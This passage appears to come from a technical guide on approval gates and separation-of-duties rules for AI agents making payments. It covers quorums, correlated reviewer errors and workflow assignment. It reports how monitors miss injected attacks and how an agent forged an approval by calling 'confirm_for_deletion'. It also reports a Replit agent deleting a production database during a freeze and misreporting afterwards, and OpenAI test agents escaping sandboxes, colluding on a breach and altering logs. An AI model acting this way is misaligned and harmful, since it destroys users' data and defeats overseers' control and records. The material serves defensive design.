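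An auditor can check fixed roles by reading the staff list before the agent makes any payments. But in an office of three, one manager's holiday may stop all approvals. A rule based on earlier steps allows more flexible staffing, but the gate has to keep a record of who did what for each invoice until the agent pays it. Amazon's temporal rules, which cover at most 24 hours of one session, couldn't detect that Keller had entered the invoice last week.

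The rule also has to name the right earlier steps. If Keller changed the supplier's account in the register, she shouldn't approve the next payment to that supplier, even if somebody else proposed it. A rule that only stops her from using two roles at once is too weak, because she could propose an invoice as a clerk, then switch roles and approve it as a manager.

### Approval teams in AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers quorums to its customers under the name Multi-party approval. An administrator names a team of at least three approvers and sets how many of them must approve a request, with a minimum of two. AWS recommends keeping this number below the size of the team. Teams that protect backups can have at most 20 approvers. These teams control access to a backup vault from a separate recovery account, an arrangement AWS intends for cases where an attacker may have compromised the main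 account.

According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the service first checks that the requester has ordinary permission for the operation. It then puts the operation on hold and emails the approvers, who can see who made the request, when, and from which account. They have 24 hours to answer, and not answering counts as a refusal. In a team of five with a threshold of three, the operation runs as soon as the third person approves, if the requester still has permission, so the other two may not get a chance to object.

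An administrator could defeat the system by filling the approval team with friends. To prevent this, AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains, changes to an active team need the team's own approval. An administrator who controls the login accounts could still reset the approvers' passwords and vote in their place. In February, AWS (2026) therefore began to require a six-digit code that it emails to the approver and that expires after ten minutes. In May, AWS (2026) extended the codes to backup vaults. The codes help only if the administrator can't also read the approvers' email.

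Teams can also fail because people leave or stop answering. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test votes, which administrators have been able to hold since March. A test vote identifies approvers who don't respond, but not those who approve everything without reading it.

AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* advises against using the service for operations that can't wait or that carry too little risk to justify the work. The service also covers only a fixed list of Amazon's own operations, so the accounts office couldn't use it for `pay`. The office would have to build a similar quorum into its own gate.

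### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires at least two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification before the organisation using the system may act on it. The rule applies only to this kind of AI output, in which software compares a face, a voice or another physical trait with a database without the person's active involvement. Those confirming the match must each verify it separately and have the necessary competence, training and authority.

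The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of software that searches a stadium's camera footage for offenders after an incident. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face or logging in to a bank account. It also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the Commission's examples involve identifying suspects, so this exception could remove the second check from some of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

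The rule won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

Recital 73 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The article requires them to verify the match "separately" but doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

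### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of bad payments, independently of the others. If the office requires two approvals, a bad payment gets through only when both reviewers miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. With three, the figure is 0.8 per cent.

A quorum of any two out of three is much weaker. A bad payment gets through if exactly two reviewers miss it (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6 per cent) or if all three do (0.8 per cent), for a total of 10.4 per cent. The office might still prefer this quorum because people are sometimes away. If each reviewer is available 90 per cent of the time, the office can reach at least two of them 97.2 per cent of the time, but all three only 72.9 per cent.

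These miss rates are too low if some fraudulent invoices would fool any reviewer. Suppose half of one reviewer's misses, or 10 per cent of all bad payments, involve invoices like these. Each reviewer then misses one in nine of the remaining 90 per cent, independently of the other. Two reviewers together miss 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)², or about 11 per cent.

| Approvals required | Bad payments missed, all misses independent | Bad payments missed, half of misses shared | Enough reviewers available |
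|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two | 4% | 11.1% | 81% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 72.9% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 13.1% | 97.2% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 11.0% | 99.1% |

If reviewers all miss the same cases, adding more reviewers cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. A new source of information, such as a phone call to the supplier, would help the office more than a third person reading the same screen.

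Adding reviewers to a team without raising the number of approvals required makes the check weaker. If all misses are independent and every member votes, requiring approval from any two of five reviewers lets through 26.3 per cent of bad payments, which is more than a single reviewer would let through. Requiring any two of twenty lets through 93 per cent, because in a team that large at least two careless approvals are almost certain.

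The share of errors that get through also changes when reviewers check different things. If only the treasurer checks the bank account, 20 per cent of wrong accounts get through, even though the warehouse manager also signs. The 4 per cent figure applies only when both people look for the same fault.

Extra required approvals also add false denials. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good payments, requiring approval from both of two reviewers blocks almost 4 per cent of good payments, while requiring a quorum of any two out of three blocks about 0.1 per cent. A quorum therefore suits an office that loses more from delayed payments than from the occasional bad payment.

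### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found not enough evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than a single check.

One possible reason is that the second check is rarely independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them, but the nurses made an independent one for only 36, or 1 per cent. For another 92.5 per cent, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, as might happen if she read out the dose she expected.

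For these doses, the researchers found no clear association between double-checking and errors. Where double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower when nurses chose to do it. The nurses who volunteered for extra checks may have been more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that the checks prevented errors. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) gave a more favourable result. In the trial, 43 pairs of nurses worked through a simulated emergency with two planted errors. The nurses noticed a wrong vial in 54 per cent of cases with a single check and 100 per cent with a double check. They noticed a wrong dose in 9 and 33 per cent of cases respectively, a difference that could be due to chance with so few pairs. Two nurses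 can evidently catch more errors than one, but they may not have the conditions to do so on a busy ward.

An approval page can influence the second reviewer in the same way if it shows that Keller has already approved. The office could hide her answer until her colleague has given his. It could also ask him to type the account number from the supplier register before the page shows the one in the request, so he can't just glance at two numbers and assume they match.

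### When extra reviewers make things worse

Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure, partly because each new guard might be an insider working with thieves. A quorum has the same weakness. If each approver has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that a team contains at least two corrupt members is 0.03 per cent for a team of three and 1.7 per cent for a team of twenty.

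People may also try less hard when they expect somebody else to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. One careful reviewer who misses 20 per cent of bad payments does better than two careless ones who each miss more than 45 per cent, since 0.45 × 0.45 is just over 0.2. The testers in Anthropic's study missed 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. Two reviewers as inattentive as that would together miss about 75 per cent, even if their misses were independent.

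Finally, Sagan warned that organisations may take greater risks because they feel protected. If the accounts office responded to a second signature by raising its payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000, the largest possible loss would rise tenfold, while the proportion of bad payments that got through would fall by less than half, with half of the misses shared.

### Language models as extra reviewers

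A company could save staff time by having a second language model review the agent's payments. This works best if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so two of the best models may share more mistakes than a company expects.

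The 60 per cent figure can't go straight into the payment arithmetic. A reviewer who misses a bad payment has only one wrong answer to give, namely "approve". The office needs to know how often two models are wrong about the same payment, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something closer to this. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors. The average, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* models are worth:

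*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Nine models therefore gave about as much information as two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

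If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of bad payments, the share that both miss is *p*² + φ × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 20 per cent and Kohli's φ, that share is 10.3 per cent, close to the 11 per cent in the example where half of the misses are shared. The correlation for payments could be quite different, because people disagree more about how sentences relate than about whether an account number is in a register.

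Newer work finds the same problem in other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged the quality of answers provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family or prompt style didn't explain the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

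If any reviewer's refusal sends a payment to a person, one model that detects fraud is enough to get the payment checked, whereas a majority vote could overrule that model. This rule also causes more false alarms, since each extra model adds its own mistaken refusals.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. However, this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

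*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an earlier study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. It also warns that vendors train their models on overlapping public data, so coming from different vendors is weak evidence that two models err independently. A company should measure how often its models make the same mistakes on invoices it has planted, and again whenever a vendor updates a model.

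Different methods may help more than different models. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks reasoning one step at a time with two that judge the whole answer. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only 2 of these. Fifteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the accounts payable office can easily combine a model that looks for suspicious wording with ordinary software that compares the account number with the register.

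*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a code reviewer from another model family shares fewer errors with the model that wrote the code, but without an outside specification it can only compare the code with itself. For a payment, the specification would be the purchase order and the supplier register. Both must also be current, because two reviewers who read the same outdated rule will make the same mistake. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that approves a vendor under an old risk threshold. The system it describes lets agents read only document versions that a person has reviewed and published.

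### Agents that approve one another

Having a review agent approve a payment agent's requests may not separate the proposer from the approver at all, even though the two agents have different names. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other". Jing's own tests left out collusion between agents, so they don't show how often this would happen.

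Agents can defeat the separation without any plan to deceive. If the payment agent can start helper agents, it might create one to "handle the approval", and the gate would receive two different session numbers. Two agents that process separate invoices might approve each other's requests because both have instructions to keep work moving. A single fraudulent email might also lead the payment agent to propose a payment and the review agent to accept it.

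The gate should therefore trace each agent back to the person or process that started it, and refuse an approval if the proposer and approver have the same origin. The proposer shouldn't choose its reviewer or write the reviewer's instructions. To guard against the fraudulent email, the company can give the review agent the proposed payment, the purchase order and the register entry, but not the email or the payment agent's explanation. Anthropic does something similar with its classifier. The review agent would miss warning signs that appear only in the email, so separate software might have to look for them.

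An agent may also get a bad request approved by repeating it. Suppose a review agent approves 20 per cent of bad payments, and its answers to repeated requests are independent. An agent that can submit the same bad payment five times has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one approval. This is a realistic concern because Jing found that models often answer the same case differently. A refusal should therefore stand until the facts change or a person reopens the case.

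Even if the two agents approving a payment are well separated, there may be nobody accountable for it. If the company wants a second signature for accountability, at least one approver has to be a person who could have refused.

### Whether the staff can complete the work

Each separation rule reduces the number of people who may take the next step. The workflow satisfiability problem is the question of whether a company can assign somebody to every step without breaking a rule. Suppose the agent has proposed a payment to a new supplier, and three different people must complete these steps:

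| Step | Who has permission |
|---|---|
| Confirm the bank account by phone | Keller, Osei |
| Approve the payment | Keller, Brandt |
| Release the money | Osei |

Only one of the four ways to fill the steps works: Keller confirms, Brandt approves and Osei releases. If Osei answers the phone and confirms the account, he breaks no rule, but nobody is left who may release the money. The gate should check whether the remaining staff could finish the other steps before it lets him confirm. *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution* (Crampton, 2005) proposes a gate that makes this kind of check.

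Trying every assignment is easy with three steps, but with 10 steps and 50 people who can do any of them, there are 50¹⁰ assignments, or about 10¹⁷. Wang and Li (2010) proved in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The rules that require different people are enough to make it hard, because assigning people under them amounts to colouring a map so that no neighbours match. Each step is a country, each person is a colour, and each rule is a border. Map colouring is a well-known hard problem when countries can have any shape and any number of separate parts, as they can here.

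Most companies can solve this problem in practice. Wang and Li showed that when the rules only require certain steps to be done by the same person or by different people, the difficulty comes mainly from the number of steps, and a payment procedure usually has few. Their software also handled cases of reasonable size efficiently.

A company also has to plan for absences. With only Keller, Brandt and Osei, one sick day stops every payment to a new supplier. If the office hires Adeyemi and gives her permission to release money, it can make these payments without any one of the four, as long as it knows in the morning who is away. But if Keller confirms an account and Brandt then goes home ill, the payment stops because Keller can't also approve it.

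Giving Adeyemi permission to approve as well solves this. If Brandt leaves, Adeyemi approves and Osei releases the money. If Osei leaves, Brandt approves and Adeyemi releases it. The office still has to choose the right person for the first step, because if Osei confirms the account and Adeyemi then leaves, nobody can release the money.

Wang and Li distinguish absences known at the start from those that occur during the work, and also consider people who leave and come back. Planning for absences during the work is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder than finding a single assignment. A small office can still check every case, as in this example.

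Wang and Li's test covers every possible group of absentees up to a chosen size, so it doesn't depend on absences being independent. The 97.2 per cent figure for a quorum of two out of three is correct only if absences are independent, but a flu outbreak could keep all three reviewers at home. If the company used agents instead, an outage at one provider could stop every agent that runs on its models.

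## Conditions under which ordering rules fail

Suppose the accounts office has written its rules correctly and has enough careful reviewers to cover a flu outbreak. The gate can still allow a fraudulent payment, because every ordering rule depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could be false in the accounts office |
|---|---|
| Every route to an effect passes through the gate | The accounts software pays all invoices marked "due" each Friday, and the agent can change that mark |
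| The trace is complete and true | The bank makes a payment that never appears in the log, so the gate allows it again |
| Related activity shares one history | Five agents pay the same supplier, and each has its own log |
| The harm is visible in the sequence | The agent takes every required step for an invoice, but the goods never arrived |

### Routes that avoid the gate

In the Friday example, the agent never calls `pay`, so the gate never tests the payment rule. To find such routes, a company can list everything that can cause money to leave its account. It can also give the bank credential only to the gate. A route missing from the list then can't move money unless some other program has its own credential, as the accounts software does here.

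A rule that exists only as an instruction to the agent has no mechanism to enforce it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a programming agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

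In the notation of the payment rule, the freeze was roughly `change_production → ONCE approved`, but no software outside the model checked it. SaaStr reports that the agent had direct access to the production database, which holds the live data, during development work. Lemkin's team had not realised that development and production shared one database. The team had repeated its instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. Repetition may make a model more likely to follow an instruction, but it did not remove the agent's ability to delete the data.

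When Lemkin asked, the agent told him it had panicked after its queries came back empty, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he then recovered the data himself. A gate should therefore take its facts from the systems behind the tools, not from the agent's reports.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now read a copy of the production database but can't change the database itself. This restriction holds whether or not the model follows instructions. It is also simpler than an ordering rule, and it suits a freeze, when no earlier step should unlock changes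 to the database. The agent might still damage live data indirectly if it writes faulty code for the app and somebody publishes it.

### What the recordings left out

Even if every call passes through the gate, the gate can only judge a call by the trace it has. Kekatos and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the study that supplied the earlier examples of time windows and payee rules. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before one kind of risky action:

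- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or a setting

They then replayed recorded runs through a monitor, without running any agents. They took 123 harmless runs from AgentDojo, along with 6,680 runs in which GPT-4o faced a planted attack. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of those 6,680 runs. They also used STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

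| Recordings | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | – |
| AgentDojo, all settings | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The AgentDojo figures for attacks cover only successful attacks. The rules flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, but there were only 123 such runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 22 to 38 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, but AgentDojo also has recordings of other models. Across 22 sets of recordings, the rules flagged 48 to 92 per cent of successful attacks and 17 to 35 per cent of harmless runs.

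A company would find it hard to act on these flags. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, then in every 1,000 runs the rules would flag about 293 harmless runs and, on average, 0.7 attacks. Only about one flag in 420 would be genuine, and a tired reviewer could easily miss it. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls.

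Most of the flags on harmless actions result from gaps in the recordings. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o recordings contains an approval, so each rule flags every action of its kind, just as a list of risky words in tool names would. This explains the poor result in banking, where both the attacker and the user want the agent to send money.

AgentDojo has no way to record an approval because its user sends only one message, at the start. STAC's users send 2.6 messages on average, but a user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks. In τ-bench, by contrast, the simulated customer gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5 per cent of the 1,980 recordings. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch when approvals are available.

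AgentDojo and STAC also record the order of events but not their times, so nobody can use these recordings to test whether a 24-hour limit on approvals stops attacks or how much legitimate work it blocks.

The 29.3 per cent is closer to the share of harmless tasks that would need at least one approval than to a false positive rate. In an office with staff to ask, a flag would normally lead to an approval request, and a rule that stops an unapproved payment is working as intended. Kekatos and colleagues didn't rerun the agents, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would fail. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a paper about agents that act on outdated information, nevertheless cites it as a measurement of false positives.

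For the same reason, the study can't show how many attacks a gate would prevent. The first flag came before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7 per cent. A gate could have refused the call in either case, but the agent might then have tried another way.

### Payments to known payees

The recordings do contain some useful history. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, an agent can fetch the account's past transactions. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs in which the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, fetch the transactions and send money. The payee's account number appears among the past transactions in the harmless run, but only in the text of an email in the attack.

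The payee rule described earlier distinguishes between these runs, so it cut harmless flags from 44 to 24 per cent while detection fell only from 79.2 to 70 per cent. The 44 per cent is lower than the 79.2 per cent for banking in the table because it counts one rule instead of all five. A similar email rule, which flags only recipients who aren't in the user's contacts or calendar, cut harmless flags from 15.2 to 10.9 per cent and detection from 42.5 to 39.2 per cent.

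The benefit is probably smaller for other models. When Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from all the recorded models, the payee rule removed 75 flags, which lowered the flag rate by about 11 percentage points. It could not have added any flags, because it is the general rule with an extra condition.

The payee rule also can't detect fraud that uses a known account. If a supplier inflates an invoice from €4,800 to €8,400, the payment would still pass, so the rule can supplement approval of the amount but can't replace it.

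### A history that others can write to

The payee rule is only as reliable as the history from which it builds its record of known accounts. When an attacker could write to that history, 94 per cent of the banking attacks the rule had flagged passed as payments to known payees.

Kekatos and colleagues repair the rule by treating an account as known only if it appeared in the answer to a look-up the agent made. Text planted by an attacker doesn't answer any look-up, so it no longer counts. With this change, none of the planted text they tested got an attack past the rule. The repaired rule caught the same 403 of 576 successful attacks and flagged the same 6 of 25 harmless runs as the original rule.

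The repair fails if the attacker can forge a look-up or controls the system that answers it. In the accounts office, a fraudster who has already changed the supplier register will pass the check, because `look_up_supplier` will return the fraudster's account. The office must also choose which tools count as look-ups. `read_inbox` should not count, because strangers write the messages it returns.

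The original and repaired rules gave identical verdicts on recordings without planted text, so the office couldn't tell which version it had by testing its gate only on last year's genuine invoices. The test would also need some false entries.

Agents can also add misleading entries. In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the record. The monitor counted the `confirm_for_deletion` call as an approval and didn't flag the deletion. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including who acted, where the data came from, which approval applied and the state before and after. These fields would let a rule distinguish a person's approval from a call by the agent, but only if the agent can't fill them in itself.

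### Harm from permitted steps

Even an accurate trace contains only the events and values that somebody chose to record. Suppose the agent handles two €4,800 invoices by looking up each supplier, getting an approval and paying the account on file. One invoice is for paper that arrived last week, and the other is for paper that nobody ordered. If the two traces differ only in the names and numbers on the invoices, an ordering rule about look-ups and approvals has to allow both payments or refuse both.

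The office can separate the two cases by having the warehouse record an event, such as `delivered(i)`, when the goods for invoice *i* arrive. The payment rule can then require this event too. This works for facts that someone can establish and enter in the log. The gate needs no definition of a delivery, but it depends on the warehouse to record deliveries correctly.

The meaning of a text is harder to reduce to an event. An ordering rule can check who will receive a letter and whether staff have approved it, but not whether the letter promises the supplier an unjustified discount. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Most of the unsafe records involve content problems, such as privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. The five rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe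 ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a record was unsafe. A separate language model could label each letter and let the rule use the label, but the gate would repeat the labeller's mistakes, as happened with MENTOR.

Harm can also come from a combination of steps that seem too minor to restrict. In 136 of the 483 STAC attacks, the last action was outside the five risky kinds. Some of these attacks ended with a change to a calendar or a spam filter. In the accounts office, staff might meet every Thursday to check the payments that go out on Friday. An agent that moved the meeting to the following Monday would use only its permission to edit the calendar, but the payments would go out unchecked.

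The office could require approval for calendar changes, but most of them are harmless, so this would mainly add interruptions. Kekatos and colleagues found the same trade-off when they corrected the classification of 54 tools by hand, bringing more tools under the rules. Detection of successful AgentDojo attacks rose from 70.1 to 79.9 per cent, but false alarms rose from 29.3 to 43.9 per cent. A narrower rule could protect only the Thursday meeting, but somebody would first have to notice that the payments depend on it.

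### Limits that each agent keeps and the group breaks

A cap on total payments limits the damage from an unforeseen fraud only if the gate counts all the relevant payments. Suppose the company wants the treasurer to sign before payments exceed €10,000 in a day, and it sets this limit for its one agent. Later it runs five copies, each with its own log and its own €10,000 limit. If each copy pays an invoice for €8,000, every trace complies with the rule, but the company has paid €40,000 without the treasurer's signature. If *n* agents each have a limit *L*, they can together pay *n* × *L*.

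One agent with several sessions can exceed the limit in the same way, if each session starts a new history, as in Amazon's service.

The company could divide the limit and allow each agent €2,000. The total would then stay within €10,000 even if the five gates never exchanged information. But no agent could pay an ordinary invoice for €4,800, even on a day with no other payments.

A shared total avoids this problem, but the gates have to update it correctly. Suppose the agents have already paid €6,000 when two of them propose payments of €3,000 at the same moment. If both gates read the total before either changes it, both payments will be allowed and the total will reach €12,000. Each gate should check the total and reserve the amount in a single operation, then release the reservation if the bank rejects the payment. The gates also need a rule for when the shared total is unavailable. Refusing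 all payments would be safe but could stop the whole office.

Agents that work in parallel also make it harder to tell what happened first. If staff withdraw an approval just before another agent uses it, two logs with slightly different clocks may show the events in the wrong order. A single log that numbers events in sequence would show which came first.

The company also has to decide which payments belong together. If invoices above €1,000 need approval, a fraudster can split €4,800 into five invoices of €960. A running total for each supplier would catch this, unless the invoices came from five supposed suppliers. A total for each bank account would catch those too, but not if each supplier had its own account. Broader totals also affect more legitimate work. Two departments that order from the same supplier in the same week might exceed the limit together, although neither has done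 anything unusual.

Some of the relevant history may belong to another organisation. If two companies share the cost of a project, a supplier's agent might send each of them the full invoice. Each company's gate would find one valid approval and one payment, and only a comparison of the two logs would reveal that the supplier had been paid twice. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Organisations that share a platform can agree on common rules, such as a shared register of paid invoices, but on the open internet there may be nobody with the authority to run such a register.

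### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, assuming they could not reach the internet or one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that both assumptions were false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained access to some of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

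The agents had no direct internet access, but they all used an internal service that supplied software packages. Until early July, many of them used the same credential for it. According to METR, the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access isn't enough if agents can reach the internet indirectly through a shared service.

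Isolation failed here, not an ordering rule, but a rule that checks each agent separately depends on the same isolation. METR found that the group achieved things its members could not have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. A gate that checked one trace at a time would have had to evaluate each experiment without information about the joint project.

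Some of the traces were also inaccurate. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered some tool-call records in roughly 7 per cent of them. The alterations it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI, the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use different logs. A gate can reduce its exposure to this problem by keeping its own record of the calls it carries out, in a place the agents can't reach.

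Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the breach. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An ordering rule that leaves no permitted way to finish a task could put an agent in a similar position. The dead ends described earlier may therefore be a security risk as well as an inconvenience, at least with very persistent models.

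OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards in its products, so an ordinary office agent may pose less risk than the breach suggests. In preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and control software from its products. Even so, the accounts office would need a gate for the remaining cases.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before the breach. On 27 June, an alert led them to the agents' improvised message board, and they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that somebody had taken over the package service and shut it down. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't recognise the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning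 signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A complete log would have helped only if somebody had connected these events and had the authority to stop the test.

OpenAI has since required two independent layers of network restrictions for high-risk work, so that one failure doesn't give agents a way out. The accounts office could add an independent layer by asking its bank to cap daily payments from the account. The bank would count every payment, whichever agent sent it and whether or not it passed through the gate. A cap of €10,000 would have stopped most of the €40,000 the five agents paid, but a fraudster could still take the first €10,000.
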